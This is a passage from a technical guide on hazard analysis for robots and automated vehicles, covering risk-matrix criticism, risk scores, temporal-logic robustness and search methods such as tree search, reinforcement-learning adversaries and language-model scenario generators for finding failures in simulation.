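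The standard has a table of 36 combinations for classes 1 and above, but adding the three class numbers gives the same levels. A sum of 7 gives A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C, 10 gives D, and anything below 7 gives QM. A fatal hazard (3) in a common situation (4) that a driver can easily control (1) adds up to 8, which is B. If nobody can control it (3), the sum is 10 and the level is D.

*Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, 2018) applied the scheme to a system that steers a car to keep it in its lane. The study, for the American road-safety agency NHTSA, covered 48 driving situations and gave each hazard its worst rating across them. When the system also controls speed and the driver is supposed to supervise it, four of the five hazards were rated B with an attentive driver and D with an inattentive one. The fifth, steering too far, was rated D in both cases.

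The analysts took driver inattention seriously because drivers had misused such systems. One study they cite found that a distracted driver needs about 0.7 s to steer after a warning, and others suggest that returning full attention to the road takes around 10 s. For vehicles that need no driver, the analysts found no clear guidance on controllability in the standard and chose C3 throughout. All five hazards were then rated D. This is a defensible way to set requirements, but a tester can't use equal ratings to decide which hazard to test first.

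### Cox's criticism

Louis Anthony Cox set out the main objections in "What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?" (2008). By his account, a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. It gives many pairs the same rating although their risks differ greatly, and it ranks some pairs in the wrong order.

Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the geometry. If risk is likelihood *p* times severity *s*, all hazards with the same risk *n* lie on the curve

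*p × s = n*,

which slopes downwards, because a likelier hazard has to be milder to carry the same risk. The borders of a matrix's cells are horizontal and vertical. No border can follow the curve, so every curve cuts through cells, with greater risks on one side of it and smaller risks on the other.

The cell's matrix shows the effect. An occasional, critical hazard can cost anything from 0.01 × 100 = 1 to 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 working days a year. A remote, critical one can cost from 0.1 to 10. The ranges overlap, so it is easy to construct a reversal:

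| Hazard | Events per year | Days lost per event | Expected days lost per year | Level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The gripper drops a casting on someone's foot | 0.012 | 110 | 1.3 | Serious |
| The arm pins a worker against the bench | 0.009 | 900 | 8.1 | Medium |

The second hazard is nearly as likely as the first and about eight times as severe, yet it gets the lower risk level. A team that works down the list would deal with the falling casting first.

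Cox's minimum requirement for a risk matrix, which he calls weak consistency, is that every hazard in the top level carries more risk than every hazard in the bottom level. He proved that a matrix can meet this requirement only if no top-level cell shares an edge with a bottom-level cell or lies in the lowest row of likelihood or the lowest column of severity. The military matrix meets both conditions. With the invented numbers, a High hazard causes at least 10 lost days a year and a Low hazard at most 1, so the matrix reliably separates these two levels. The misranked hazards are in the middle levels, where most disagreements about priorities are likely to arise.

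Cox showed that, under two further conditions, a three-by-three matrix with three colours can be coloured in only one way: green along the bottom row and the left column, red in the top right corner, and yellow elsewhere. Even this colouring is awkward for safety work, because a 30% chance of the worst possible outcome is green if both scales run from 0 to 1 in equal thirds.

The errors are worst when likelihood (*p*) and severity (*s*) are negatively correlated, meaning that the severe events are the rare ones. In a two-by-two matrix with both scales split at 0.5, a hazard is Low if both its values are below the split, High if both are above, and Medium otherwise. If all the hazards lie on the line *p* = 0.75 − *s*, a Medium hazard has one value above 0.5 and the other below 0.25, and their product is less than 0.125. A Low hazard has both values between 0.25 and 0.5, and their product is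 more than 0.125. Every Low hazard is therefore a greater risk than every Medium one, so the matrix ranks every such pair wrongly, while a coin toss would get half of them right on average.

Robots that work near people probably have this kind of pattern, since light bumps are common and crushing injuries are rare.

### The replies

Julian Talbot (2018), who writes on risk management, defends the matrix as a quick way to get results from a workshop and to present complicated risks on one page. He replies to Cox that the faults belong to badly designed matrices and that hardly anyone uses a two-by-two matrix. This is a fair reply to the coin-tossing example, but it does not solve the geometric problem, because the reversal between the casting and the bench occurred in a matrix with 20 cells. Adding more classes makes the errors smaller but cannot remove them.

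Many matrices also seem to be badly designed. JPT, a magazine for petroleum engineers, describes a review in which most of the papers examined had coloured their matrices inconsistently, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones. Wolters Kluwer quotes Cox conceding that a matrix can be very useful when likelihood and severity rise together. The company advises spending time on accident scenarios and on checking that the critical safeguards work, instead of debating whether a probability is a 3 or a 4.

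Leveson knew of no scientific evaluation of how accurate or reliable risk matrices are in practice, and offers cases from her own work instead. The official risk assessment of an upgraded Black Hawk helicopter rated the loss of displayed flight information as catastrophic but improbable, which is Medium in the matrix above. The assessors considered it improbable because of duplicate hardware and careful software development. An STPA study then found realistic causes for this failure and for every other one they had dismissed as improbable. In another case, a naval vessel entered service based on its official assessment and collided with a nuclear submarine within two months, in circumstances resembling a scenario from an STPA study its owners had ignored. Leveson devised STPA and calls this evidence anecdotal, but the cases do show the mistake of rating a failure as improbable after considering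 only broken parts.

A sensible compromise is to use the matrix for a first sorting and keep the numbers behind each rating. Multiplying likelihood by severity for the casting and the bench would have revealed the reversal immediately.

### Likelihood when the controller is learned

Severity is easier to rate than likelihood. An engineer can calculate how hard an arm of known weight and speed will hit, regardless of what controls it. Engineers can estimate the likelihood of a worn brake from records of similar brakes, but Leveson argues that such records are little help with new designs and no help with software, which does not wear out. Most software-related accidents come from flawed requirements, and a second copy of the program has the same flaw.

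A neural network makes this even harder. It may handle a million ordinary situations well but fail every time a worker carries a sheet of reflective metal. Its failure rate then equals the rate at which workers carry such sheets, so the same network could be safe in one factory and dangerous in another. Retraining can change which situations cause failures, so earlier failure records may no longer apply. The standards offer little help, and DGUV notes that the software section of ISO 13849-1 has no specific requirements for artificial intelligence.

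People are also bad at guessing how likely an event is. Leveson, drawing on work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, writes that people stop looking once they have found one cause, and that they judge an event unlikely if they cannot easily think of a way for it to happen. Few people can picture how a network with millions of parameters would go wrong, so its failures seem rarer than they are.

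Leveson's alternative is to rate each cause by the strength of the available controls:

1. Designers can eliminate the cause.
2. They can make it rarer through the design.
3. The system or its operators can detect the problem and limit the harm.
4. Only training and procedures are available.

For the side approach, a longer monitored floor would belong in the second class and a yellow line in the fourth. This scale is useful because an engineer can check which controls exist even before there is a machine to observe. But it leaves out how often people are exposed, and it is unclear where to put a network that has had extra training on the dangerous situation, since the training might have made the failure rarer or only moved it to other situations. Until tests or records supply an estimate, the entry for a learned controller should often be a range, such as "remote to probable", which runs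 from Medium to High in the critical column.

### Rating instructions to a household robot

*GuardianBench* (Lu, Liu et al., 2026) applies severity and likelihood scales to instructions. The benchmark has 1,512 generated scenes, each with one hazardous and one safe instruction. In one scene, a living room contains a scented candle, a lighter and a window with curtains. Lighting the candle on the coffee table is safe, but lighting it and putting it on the windowsill could start a fire.

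Trained experts scored each hazardous instruction from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for severity. Likelihood runs from "impossible" to "imminent" and assumes the robot carries out the instruction. Severity runs from "negligible" to "critical". The risk score is the product of the two, and Lu and colleagues kept only hazardous instructions with a risk score of 9 or more.

Multiplying class numbers in this way can give odd results. A small spill (severity 2) that is bound to happen (likelihood 5) scores 10 and counts as unsafe, while a severe injury (4) that is very unlikely (2) scores 8, so the instruction is left out of the benchmark. Multiplying also counts a severe injury as exactly twice as bad as a small spill, although the severity numbers only rank them.

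The project also measured how far raters agree, which is rare. When annotators independently rescored a sample, they reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is high, but it measures agreement on the final safety label, not on the scores, so two annotators could count as agreeing even if one scored an instruction 3 × 3 and the other 5 × 5. That hardly matters for deciding whether to carry out or refuse an instruction, but an engineer ranking hazards needs agreement on the scores.

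Lu and colleagues then asked vision-language models, which answer questions about images, to judge the instructions. The 13 models in the main comparison approved 88% of the safe instructions but caught only 30% of the hazardous ones. They judged both instructions correctly in 24% of the scenes. On 50 real photographs, a slightly larger group of models judged both instructions correctly 49% of the time. Extra training on the benchmark's examples raised one small model's score on held-out scenes from 28% to 91%, so the task is learnable. The models date from 2025 and newer ones may do better, but an engineer who wants a model to rate hazards should first test it on similar pairs of safe and hazardous instructions.

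### Dividing the simulation budget

A simulation run is useful only if its result could change what the engineers do, so giving each hazard runs in proportion to its risk is a poor rule. The side approach has the highest rating in the cell, but the engineers already know from simple arithmetic that the floor is too short, and thousands of runs would only confirm it. They should correct the layout and keep a few runs to check the correction.

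More runs should go to hazards with severe consequences and an uncertain likelihood. For a budget of 10,000 runs, a reasonable division might be:

| Target of the search | Severity and likelihood | Level | Runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Someone walks in from the side | Critical, probable | High | 500 |
| The controller releases the stop while a worker kneels at the bench | Critical, occasional | Serious | 4,000 |
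| The arm pins a worker against the bench | Critical, remote | Medium | 2,000 |
| A cleaner climbs onto the bench at night and the arm strikes their head | Catastrophic, improbable | Medium | 1,500 |
| The arm knocks a plastic part onto the floor | Negligible, occasional | Low | 500 |
| Any injury, with no particular hazard in mind | Not rated | None | 1,500 |

The exact figures are a matter of judgement. The cleaner gets 1,500 runs because "improbable" is a guess about what people do when nobody is watching, and if that guess is wrong, someone could die. Leveson warns that potentially catastrophic events with a low estimated frequency get less attention than they deserve, given how inaccurate the estimates are.

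The plastic part gets a small share of the test runs in case its severity rating is wrong, for instance because the part could land where a worker is about to step. Suppose this happens in one in 500 possible scenarios. The chance of finding at least one such scenario is about 10% with 50 random runs and about 63% with 500. A guided search should do better, but it also needs enough runs to learn from.

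The last row covers hazards that nobody listed and combinations of hazards that look harmless individually. Leveson's example is a helicopter crew that loses several instruments at once in poor visibility. Assessors usually rate each loss separately, because even twenty minor faults make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. The search still needs a rule for what counts as an injury, but the simulated people should be able to move as freely as the model allows.

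The division of test runs should change as results come in. If the unassigned runs reveal a new way for people to get hurt, the analysts add it to the hazard list, rate it and give it a share of the next round. They should not estimate its likelihood from the number of failures, because the adversary searches for failures.

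## Turning a hazard into scenarios a computer can search

Engineers can use a ranked list of hazards to decide how to divide their simulation runs. But a simulator cannot run an entry such as "the safety controller commands a stop too late". Someone first has to write a rule for detecting the failure, choose which circumstances may vary and by how much, and list what the simulated people may do.

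*Workflows for safety engineers*, from the vehicle development and testing standards association ASAM, sets out these steps for OpenSCENARIO, a language for describing driving scenarios. The engineer starts with a stub, a fragment that covers only the moment before a supposed accident, such as another car overtaking, cutting in at a short distance and braking hard. The engineer then removes conditions that do not matter, such as the type of vehicle, since a truck or a motorcycle might have the same effect. Next, the engineer adds the context, such as a motorway in poor visibility, and a condition to monitor, such as a gap of less than 1 m at more than 10 km/h. After that, the engineer adds details such as weather and roadside objects, finds out which parameters affect the result, and creates variants.

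For the invented robot cell, the stub could be "a worker steps onto the monitored floor at the side while the arm is moving". Without the unnecessary conditions, it becomes "a person steps onto the monitored floor, anywhere and at any speed, while the arm is moving".

### The rule that recognises a failure

Huck gives two examples of safety specifications for a robot that works near people. Rule A forbids any contact with a moving robot. Rule B allows contact up to a force limit, which is different for each part of the body. If *v* is the robot's speed, *dᵢ* its distance from body part *i*, *Fᵢ* the contact force and *Lᵢ* the limit, a state is safe if:

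- Rule A: *v* = 0, or *dᵢ* > 0 for every *i*.
- Rule B: for every *i*, *dᵢ* > 0 or *Fᵢ* < *Lᵢ*.

An error in the specification can invalidate the whole search. One equation in Huck's thesis reverses the inequality in rule B, so a contact would count as safe only if it exceeded the limit. A later equation has it right. Engineers can catch such errors by trying the rule on a few states whose answers they already know. For the cell, one of these states should be a hand that the resting arm is pressing against the bench (H2). Rule A does not flag this state, so the cell needs rule B as well.

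### Parameters and ranges

A triggering condition becomes a parameter with a lower and an upper limit. For the late stop in the cell, the list might be:

| Circumstance | Parameter | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direction of approach | Point where the person steps onto the monitored floor | Anywhere along the front or side |
| Haste | Speed of approach | 0.5–3.0 m/s |
| Dark overalls | Distance the person covers before the scanner detects them | 0–0.3 m |
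| Timing | Point in the arm's work cycle when the person enters | 0–100% |

The limits partly determine what the search can find. At the front there is 1.0 m of monitored floor and the arm needs 0.5 s to stop, so a person whom the scanner detects *x* metres late reaches the moving arm if they are faster than

*(1.0 − x) / 0.5* m/s.

With *x* = 0 this is 2.0 m/s, and with *x* = 0.3 it is 1.4 m/s. If the analyst had capped the speed at the standard walking pace of 1.6 m/s, the search could find a collision at the front only when the scanner was more than 0.2 m late. If the analyst had also left out the overalls, the front would look safe.

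Some inputs change during the run, such as the pressure on a car's pedals. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes a common simplification, in which the search chooses values at evenly spaced times and the program joins them with straight lines. Ten seconds of throttle and brake, with one value for each pedal at the start and after each second, then take 22 numbers. With these one-second gaps, the search can't produce a brake press that lasts a fifth of a second.

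### Hazard analysis as a search problem

Huck writes the whole problem as a list of five items,

*⟨M, s₀, S, B, spec⟩*,

where *M* is the simulation, *s₀* the starting state, *S* the set of all states the simulation can represent, *B* the person's possible behaviours and *spec* the safety specification.

The search tries one behaviour at a time and checks each state along the way. Huck assumes that the robot always responds the same way to the same behaviour. That is reasonable for a pre-programmed industrial arm. Where the stopping distance varies, the analyst can assume the worst case. If a robot's controller picks its actions partly at random, the input must include the random seed so that the analyst can replay a failure.

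Huck's grid world, in which a detour defeats the safety stop, is small enough to follow by hand. Its state consists of the person's position *(x, y)* and whether the robot is working or stopped. The person starts at (0, 0) and can move one square in any of four directions. The robot stands still at (0, 3), so the only unsafe state is (0, 3, working). The robot takes as long to stop as the person takes to make two moves.

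| Route | Move | New position | Monitored? | Robot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | 1 | (0, 1) | Yes, stop begins | Working |
| | 2 | (0, 2) | Yes | Working |
| | 3 | (0, 3) | At the robot | Stopped |
| Detour | 1–2 | (−1, 0), (−2, 0) | No | Working |
| | 3–5 | (−2, 1), (−2, 2), (−2, 3) | No | Working |
| | 6 | (−1, 3) | Yes, stop begins | Working |
| | 7 | (0, 3) | At the robot | Working |

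The analyst doesn't need to specify that detours are dangerous, because the search only tries sequences of moves and checks for the unsafe state. A computer can try all 4⁷ = 16,384 sequences of seven moves almost instantly. But if the analyst limits the sequences to six moves, the search can't find this detour.

### What the simulated person may do

*Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation* builds a search space from mistakes workers make. It starts with the correct sequence of actions and allows four kinds of error: inserting an action, omitting one, substituting one for another, and swapping two adjacent actions. In the paper's example, the worker should walk to a storage table, pick up a part, wait for a driverless vehicle to pass, walk back to the robot, put the part down and wait again. A worker who omits the first wait may walk into the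 vehicle's path.

If a worker can take any of four actions at each of six steps, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 possible sequences. Many make no sense, such as those where the worker puts down a part they are not holding. A state machine that tracks where the worker and the part are rules these out and leaves 266. The worker's walking speed and the two coordinates of where they put the part can also vary. With five values for each, every sequence has 125 versions, so the state machine reduces the total from 512,000 to 33,250.

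If too many sequences still remain, the program first tries those with the fewest errors, on the assumption that very erratic behaviour is rare. The number of errors is only a rough guide to likelihood, since impatient workers may skip a wait every day. Huck and colleagues also acknowledge that their simulated worker never leaves the usual walking path. A search with that limitation would miss the flaw in the invented cell, where the danger arises when a worker approaches from the side.

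In his thesis, Huck uses a more compact kind of state machine, the extended finite automaton, which adds variables and conditions. At his example workstation, a variable *P* records where the part is: 0 for the storage table, 1 for the worker's hands and 2 for the robot. The action "put the part down at the robot" requires *P* = 1 and sets *P* to 2. The worker therefore cannot put down a part before picking one up, because *P* is still 0. The automaton runs alongside the simulation, and at each step the search chooses only from the actions the automaton allows. Without such limits, the search might waste runs on impossible behaviour or drive the simulator into an error.

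An overly strict condition can make the search miss a hazard. Huck's automaton lets the worker press the control panel buttons only when *P* is not 1, meaning the worker's hands are empty. One of these buttons overrides the safety stop. A real worker could hold a small part in one hand and press the button with the other, but the search never includes this case. It is safer to exclude only physically impossible actions and keep those that are awkward, forbidden or foolish.

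### Designing a risk score

Until a search finds its first failure, the safety specification gives no sign of whether it is getting closer. A risk score supplies the missing information. For arms that work near people, Huck uses a score with three cases, where *d* is the distance in metres between the robot and the nearest body part:

- 0, if the robot moves at or below a critical speed, typically 0.25 m/s.
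- *e⁻ᵈ*, if it is faster but not touching the person.
- *F/L + 1*, if it is faster and touching the person, where *F* is the contact force and *L* the limit for that part of the body.

| Situation | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Arm at 0.2 m/s, person 0.1 m away | 0 |
| Arm at 1 m/s, person 2 m away | 0.14 |
| Arm at 1 m/s, person 0.1 m away | 0.90 |
| Arm at 1 m/s, contact at half the force limit | 1.5 |
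| Arm at 1 m/s, contact at the force limit | 2.0 |

The program calculates the score at every time step and keeps the highest value of the run. Adding 1 in the third case ensures that any contact outranks any near miss. Huck considered using 1/*d* for near misses but rejected it because tiny gaps would get enormous scores. He recommends building the score from the same quantities as the specification and making it respond to small changes in behaviour, because a flat score gives the search no guidance.

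By that standard, this score suits only one of the cell's two hazards. It rises as someone approaches the moving arm, but it is 0 when the arm is at rest and has trapped a hand against the bench. A search for trapped hands would need a different score, perhaps the clamping force divided by its limit.

Unlike risk in ISO 12100, the score leaves out probability, for which Huck gives two reasons. First, he would need a model of how likely a worker is to behave in each possible way, which takes a lot of data and would be valid only for the task it came from. Second, even with such a model, estimating the severity of what might follow would take many repeated simulations, and the score is supposed to save simulations. Both reasons are sound for a number that only guides a search. But because the score leaves out probability, nobody should copy it into a risk assessment, which Huck leaves to human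 experts.

### When the score leads the search astray

Huck reports a case in which a simulated worker had to get past a safety mat that covered only the front of a robot cell. On the left, the worker could reach a fast-moving part of the arm, but on the right only a slow part near its base. In one run, the search settled on the right, where the contact scored well but stayed below the force limit, and missed the dangerous collision on the left. The score ranked the two collisions correctly, but the search had got stuck at a local maximum.

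In another of Huck's cases, the reward discouraged collisions. A simulated worker received a reward at every step for getting dangerously close to a mobile robot, and a collision ended the run. The worker learned to cause repeated near misses without ever colliding. For example, under the arm's score, ten steps at a distance of 0.2 m earn 10 × 0.82 = 8.2, while a collision at the force limit earns 2 and ends the run. When the reward was instead the highest single score of the run, the behaviour almost disappeared.

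### Temporal logic as an alternative

Temporal logic is a notation for rules about time, such as "the speed must stay below 120 for the next 30 seconds". Fainekos and Pappas, in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (2009), proposed giving such rules a numerical value, called robustness, instead of "true" or "false". A positive value means the system keeps the rule, a negative value means it breaks the rule, and the size is the margin. The search tries to push this value below zero. Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini, in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (2019), use the speed rule as an example. Its robustness is the smallest value of 120 minus the speed during the 30 seconds, so a car that peaks at 100 has a robustness of 20, one that peaks at 115 has 5, and one that peaks at 130 has −10.

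The score of a longer rule combines the scores of its parts. "And" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, "always" takes the minimum over time, and "eventually" takes the maximum. The engineer writes only the rule, and the score follows from it. This removes one weakness of a hand-made risk score, because a negative value always means the run has broken the rule. The search can still get stuck at a local optimum. The minima and maxima also give the function kinks and several separate valleys, and *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* notes that search methods that need no derivatives are therefore widely used.

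Robustness has a difficulty with units, which Zhang and colleagues call the scale problem. Their example is a rule that a car's speed must exceed 20 km/h whenever its engine turns faster than 4,000 revolutions per minute. Logically, this means "the engine is at or below 4,000, or the speed is above 20", so the robustness at each moment is the larger of

*4,000 − engine speed* and *road speed − 20*.

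At 3,000 revolutions per minute and 25 km/h, the two values are 1,000 and 5, and the robustness is 1,000. If the car slows to 21 km/h, it is much closer to breaking the second part of the rule, but the robustness is still 1,000. Measuring the engine in revolutions per hour makes the imbalance sixty times worse. Zhang and colleagues solve this by having the program choose which part of the rule to work on, based on where it has recently made more progress relative to that part's scale. The problem matters in practice because most industrial specifications have the form "if this happens, that must follow". The rule for the robot cell has the same form: if someone is within reach, the arm must be at rest.

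Another problem with such a rule is that a run in which nobody enters the cell satisfies it trivially. *SafeManip* (2026), a benchmark that checks temporal-logic rules on simulated robot arms, avoids this by scoring safety per triggering event, so a robot gets no credit for situations it never faced. *SPECOLA* (2026), a tool for evaluating robots in simulation, uses robustness to distinguish between policies with the same success rate and to pick out runs worth watching. Both rely on exact positions from the simulator, which a real robot's sensors could not supply.

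### From HARA entries to driving simulations

Writing each scenario as a program takes time, so *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (Chandra Shekar and Arab, 2025) uses a language model to do it. The model receives a structured description from a HARA: the scenario type, road users, weather and light, triggering event, and parameter ranges. It then writes Python code for CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The system under test was CARLA's built-in autopilot.

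Chandra Shekar and Arab report that, across 200 generated scenarios, 94.2% of the code was free of syntax errors, 91.5% matched the intended meaning, and 89.3% was complete. A share of 200 whole programs would be a multiple of 0.5%, and 94.2% is not, so that figure may be based on smaller pieces of code. The share that matched the intended meaning matters most for safety, because a program with a syntax error fails at once, while one that runs but simulates the wrong situation produces results that look normal. If 91.5% refers to whole scenarios, 17 of the 200 did not match the intended meaning.

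The method was fast, producing 1,000 scenarios in 2.3 hours, compared with 45 hours for manual coding. Chandra Shekar and Arab also report perfect coverage. They divided five parameters into bins: seven for the car's speed, five for the speed of the pedestrian or cyclist, eight for the angle of approach, nine for the starting distance and six for the time of appearance. Their coverage index is the average share of bins visited:

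*(7/7 + 5/5 + 8/8 + 9/9 + 6/6) / 5 = 1.0*.

However, the bins form 7 × 5 × 8 × 9 × 6 = 15,120 combinations, so the 1,024 runs covered at most 6.8% of them. Just nine runs could produce an index of 1.0, if each used a different starting distance and together they covered every bin of the other parameters. Those nine runs could easily miss a collision that happens only at high speed and a short distance.

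Software testers have stricter measures, which require the tests to include every pair or every triple of values. Standard constructions for five parameters of this size need surprisingly few runs:

| What the tests must include | Runs that are enough |
| --- | --- |
| Every value of every parameter | 9 |
| Every pair of values | 81 |
| Every triple of values | 729 |
| Every combination | 15,120 |

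The 1,024 runs could therefore have included every triple, which would have been a much stronger result than an index of 1.0.

Chandra Shekar and Arab also report testing 87% of the critical combinations, such as high speed with little time to react, but they do not give the counts. Their 1,024 runs could cover 87% only if at most 1,177 of the 15,120 combinations count as critical, so the figure depends heavily on how they defined "critical".

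Their summary of results also lists a collision in which the car never came closer than 30 m to the obstacle. They rate it as low risk because the car braked early, but this is impossible, so the collision, the distance or both must be wrong. Checking that every recorded collision has a distance near zero would have caught the error.

### A campus bus

In *Cascaded Safety Analysis and Test Scenario Generation Techniques for Autonomous Driving*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) connect the analysis to the tests more closely. They analyzed WATonoBus, a low-speed automated shuttle at the University of Waterloo in Canada. They drew the control structure for STPA, then applied HAZOP guide words to each of five software modules and used the results to identify unsafe control actions. They found 35 malfunctions and five hazardous conditions of the whole vehicle.

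The guide words also supplied parameters. Applied to perception, "less than intended" means that the bus locates objects less accurately, and Sun and colleagues turned this into an adjustable error in the positions given to the planning software. This let them simulate the inaccuracy that bad weather would cause without simulating the snow or fog itself. The approach takes little effort, but it is realistic only if the errors resemble those of the real sensors. Sun and colleagues list modelling the errors on real data as future work.

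The scenarios form a tree that starts from a simple road layout. Each level below it fixes one discrete choice, such as the number or type of vehicles. At a T-junction, each of five positions can be empty or hold a car, a truck or a bus, and up to two pedestrians can be present, which gives 4⁵ × 3 = 3,072 configurations. Within each configuration, the program varies continuous quantities such as speeds and waiting times. In 1,130 configurations (37%), at least one version led to an error. This percentage is a poor measure of how safe the bus is, because a junction with five trucks counts as much as an empty one.

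To save runs, the team increased the perception error step by step and stopped once the bus failed too often, which happened at about 0.47 m in the lane-following test. This avoided at least 53% of the cases along that parameter, but it assumes that a bus that fails with a small error will also fail with a larger one. The assumption is usually sensible, though a large error could make the bus brake for an obstacle that isn't there and avoid a crash by luck.

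Experts also removed scenarios they considered unrealistic, such as forbidden U-turns and reversing. Sun and colleagues concede that real drivers sometimes reverse where the tests assume they don't. The filter suits their aim, which was to find failures for which the bus would be responsible rather than every possible collision, but passengers can also be hurt in crashes that the bus didn't cause.

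The tests revealed a problem that STPA had missed. The bus got stuck in the middle of the junction when other vehicles were in two particular positions.

### Linking the analysis to the tests

Each test should be linked to the hazard it came from. For the side approach to the cell, the links run from injury to a person (L1), to the moving arm with someone in reach (H1), to the late stop, and then to the short monitored floor at the side. They continue to the safety rule, the parameter ranges and the individual runs. If the engineers later lengthen the monitored floor, they can follow the links to see which runs to repeat. They can also find hazards that nobody has tested, because those have no linked runs.

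Simulation results should also feed back into the hazard analysis. *Leveraging Simulation and Automation for STPA* (Canny, 2026), a presentation by the software company MathWorks, gives a fictional example of a helicopter mode that smooths the ride in level flight. The analysis lists an unsafe control action in which the pilot permits the mode when the helicopter is not level. It isn't obvious why a pilot would do this, but a simulation suggests how it could happen. The mode switches on only after a five-second delay, and a gust of wind during the delay leads to the hazard. This gives the engineers the start of a loss scenario, and they keep the test so they can rerun it whenever the design changes.

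ASAM describes in more detail how simulation findings feed back into the hazard analysis. After an incident in a simulation, the engineer extracts the underlying situation, the parameter values and the behaviour of the other road users, and finds out which of these affected the result. The engineer then adds the triggering conditions to the hazard analysis, if possible with an estimate of how often they occur, which usually has to come from other data. A finding may not fit the existing entries, as with the stuck bus. The analysis of WATonoBus had listed collisions, wrong paths and broken traffic rules as hazards, and a bus standing still in a junction is not clearly any of these. The engineers may therefore have to add a new hazard before they can link the test to the analysis.

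## Choosing and running the search for failures

A search algorithm decides which scenario to simulate next. In *Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Automation Systems*, 500 runs of a simulated workstation took about half an hour, so the algorithm can try only a tiny share of the possible scenarios.

### Random sampling and tree search

The simplest algorithm picks scenarios at random. If a share *p* of all scenarios ends in failure, the chance that *n* runs include at least one failure is

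*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*.

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one failure by random sampling, a tester needs about 3/*p* runs, where *p* is the fraction of scenarios that fail. That is 60 runs if one scenario in 20 fails, but 300,000 if one in 100,000 does. Random sampling needs no risk score. Because earlier results don't affect later choices, it can't get stuck in one region of the scenario space, but it also doesn't get better at finding failures.

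Monte Carlo tree search keeps a record of what it has tried. The root of the tree is the starting state, and each branch is an action by the simulated person. Every run has four stages:

1. Starting at the root, the algorithm follows branches that are already in the tree.
2. When it reaches a state that is not in the tree, it adds it.
3. From there it picks random actions until the run ends.
4. It updates the average reward of every branch it followed.

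In stage 1, the algorithm takes the action with the highest value of

*Q + c√(ln N / n)*,

where *Q* is the average reward after that action, *N* is the number of visits to the state, *n* is how often the algorithm has tried the action there, and *c* is a constant. The second term favours neglected actions. Suppose the algorithm has been at the entrance of the invented robot cell 20 times. It went to the front 15 times, with an average reward of 0.6, and to the side five times, with an average of 0.5. With *c* = 0.5, the front gets 0.82 and the side 0.89, so it tries the side again. With *c* = 0.1, the front wins by 0.64 to 0.58, and the search may take a long time to discover that the side is more dangerous.

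With very many possible actions, the algorithm would hardly ever try the same one twice, so its average for each action would be unreliable. A common remedy, progressive widening, limits the number of different actions tried at a state to about *kNᵅ*, where *N* is the number of visits to that state. With *k* = 0.5 and *α* = 0.85, the limit is about 25 actions after 100 visits.

### Learned adversaries

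A tree describes one starting state. A reinforcement-learning adversary can instead learn a policy, usually a neural network, that picks suitable actions in states it has never visited. The policy can also choose from a continuous range of actions, such as any walking speed up to a limit. However, training the network can take many runs.

Huck used this approach for a mobile robot that drives among workers on a factory floor. The simulated worker chose a speed and a turning rate at each step, and learned through proximal policy optimization, an algorithm that limits how far the policy can change in one update. The robot had one laser scanner at the front and one at the back. The worker learned to wait until the robot was passing and then step into the gap between the two scanner zones. Both versions of the learned adversary caused more critical collisions than random movement did, but the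 collisions were only slightly more varied, so much of the increase came from similar collisions.

*STPA-RL* (2024) uses reinforcement learning to look for loss scenarios in the fourth step of STPA. (The similarly named *RL-STPA* examines a robot's trained policy.) The example in *STPA-RL* is a platform screen door, the barrier between a railway platform and the track. The STPA results supply the states, actions and rewards, and a path that leads the learner to a hazardous state is a candidate loss scenario. This gives analysts a sequence of events to examine where they might otherwise have only a general cause. As with any search, the learner can only combine events that analysts put in the model.

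### Gradient-based search

When the parameters are continuous and the risk score changes smoothly, an algorithm can calculate which small change would make the scenario more dangerous. At the front of the robot cell, a person walks at speed *v*, and the scanner detects them *x* metres late. When the arm comes to rest, the distance still separating them from its reach is

*m = (1.0 − x) − 0.5v*.

An extra metre of lateness reduces *m* by 1, and an extra metre per second reduces it by 0.5. The search changes each parameter in proportion to its effect. Starting from *v* = 1.2 and *x* = 0.1, with a step size of 0.2, it proceeds as follows:

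| Step | Speed *v* (m/s) | Lateness *x* (m) | Remaining distance *m* (m) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.3 (upper limit) | 0.00 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.3 (upper limit) | −0.05: the arm is still moving |

Few simulators provide these derivatives. A tester can estimate them by changing one parameter at a time, but each step then requires 23 runs for a scenario with 22 parameters. The method also fails where the score is flat or jumps, for example when a person crosses the edge of a scanner zone.

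A single search of this kind ends at a single failure. Stein variational gradient descent moves a group of *n* scenarios together and keeps them apart. It updates each scenario *xᵢ* by

*xᵢ ← xᵢ + (ε/n) Σⱼ [k(xⱼ, xᵢ) ∇log p(xⱼ) + ∇ₓⱼ k(xⱼ, xᵢ)]*,

where *ε* is the step size, *p* is a function that the tester makes larger for more dangerous scenarios, and *k* is a measure of how close two scenarios are. The first term in the brackets moves the group towards danger, and the second pushes neighbouring scenarios apart. In the cell, some of the group could end up at the front and some at the side. The method still needs derivatives, and scenarios that all start near the front may never reach the side.

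### Proposals from language models

A language model can propose a coherent scenario, such as a van hiding a cyclist, but an optimiser is better at finding the exact speeds at which the cyclist gets hit. SCENGE (2025), a system for testing automated vehicles, combines the two. Its language model reads a description of an ordinary traffic scene and invents a road user who poses a threat. An optimiser then adjusts the paths of the surrounding vehicles so that they block the car's view and leave it less room to manoeuvre. Across several driving systems, the collision rate was on average 31.96% higher than with earlier scenario generators.

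That gain is useful for provoking crashes, but a collision rate does not measure how many different weaknesses a search has exposed. A generator that causes the same crash in every test has a perfect rate. Blocking the view and the escape routes may also produce crashes that no driver could avoid.

The choice between the algorithms depends mostly on how rare the failures are and what kind of choices the adversary makes:

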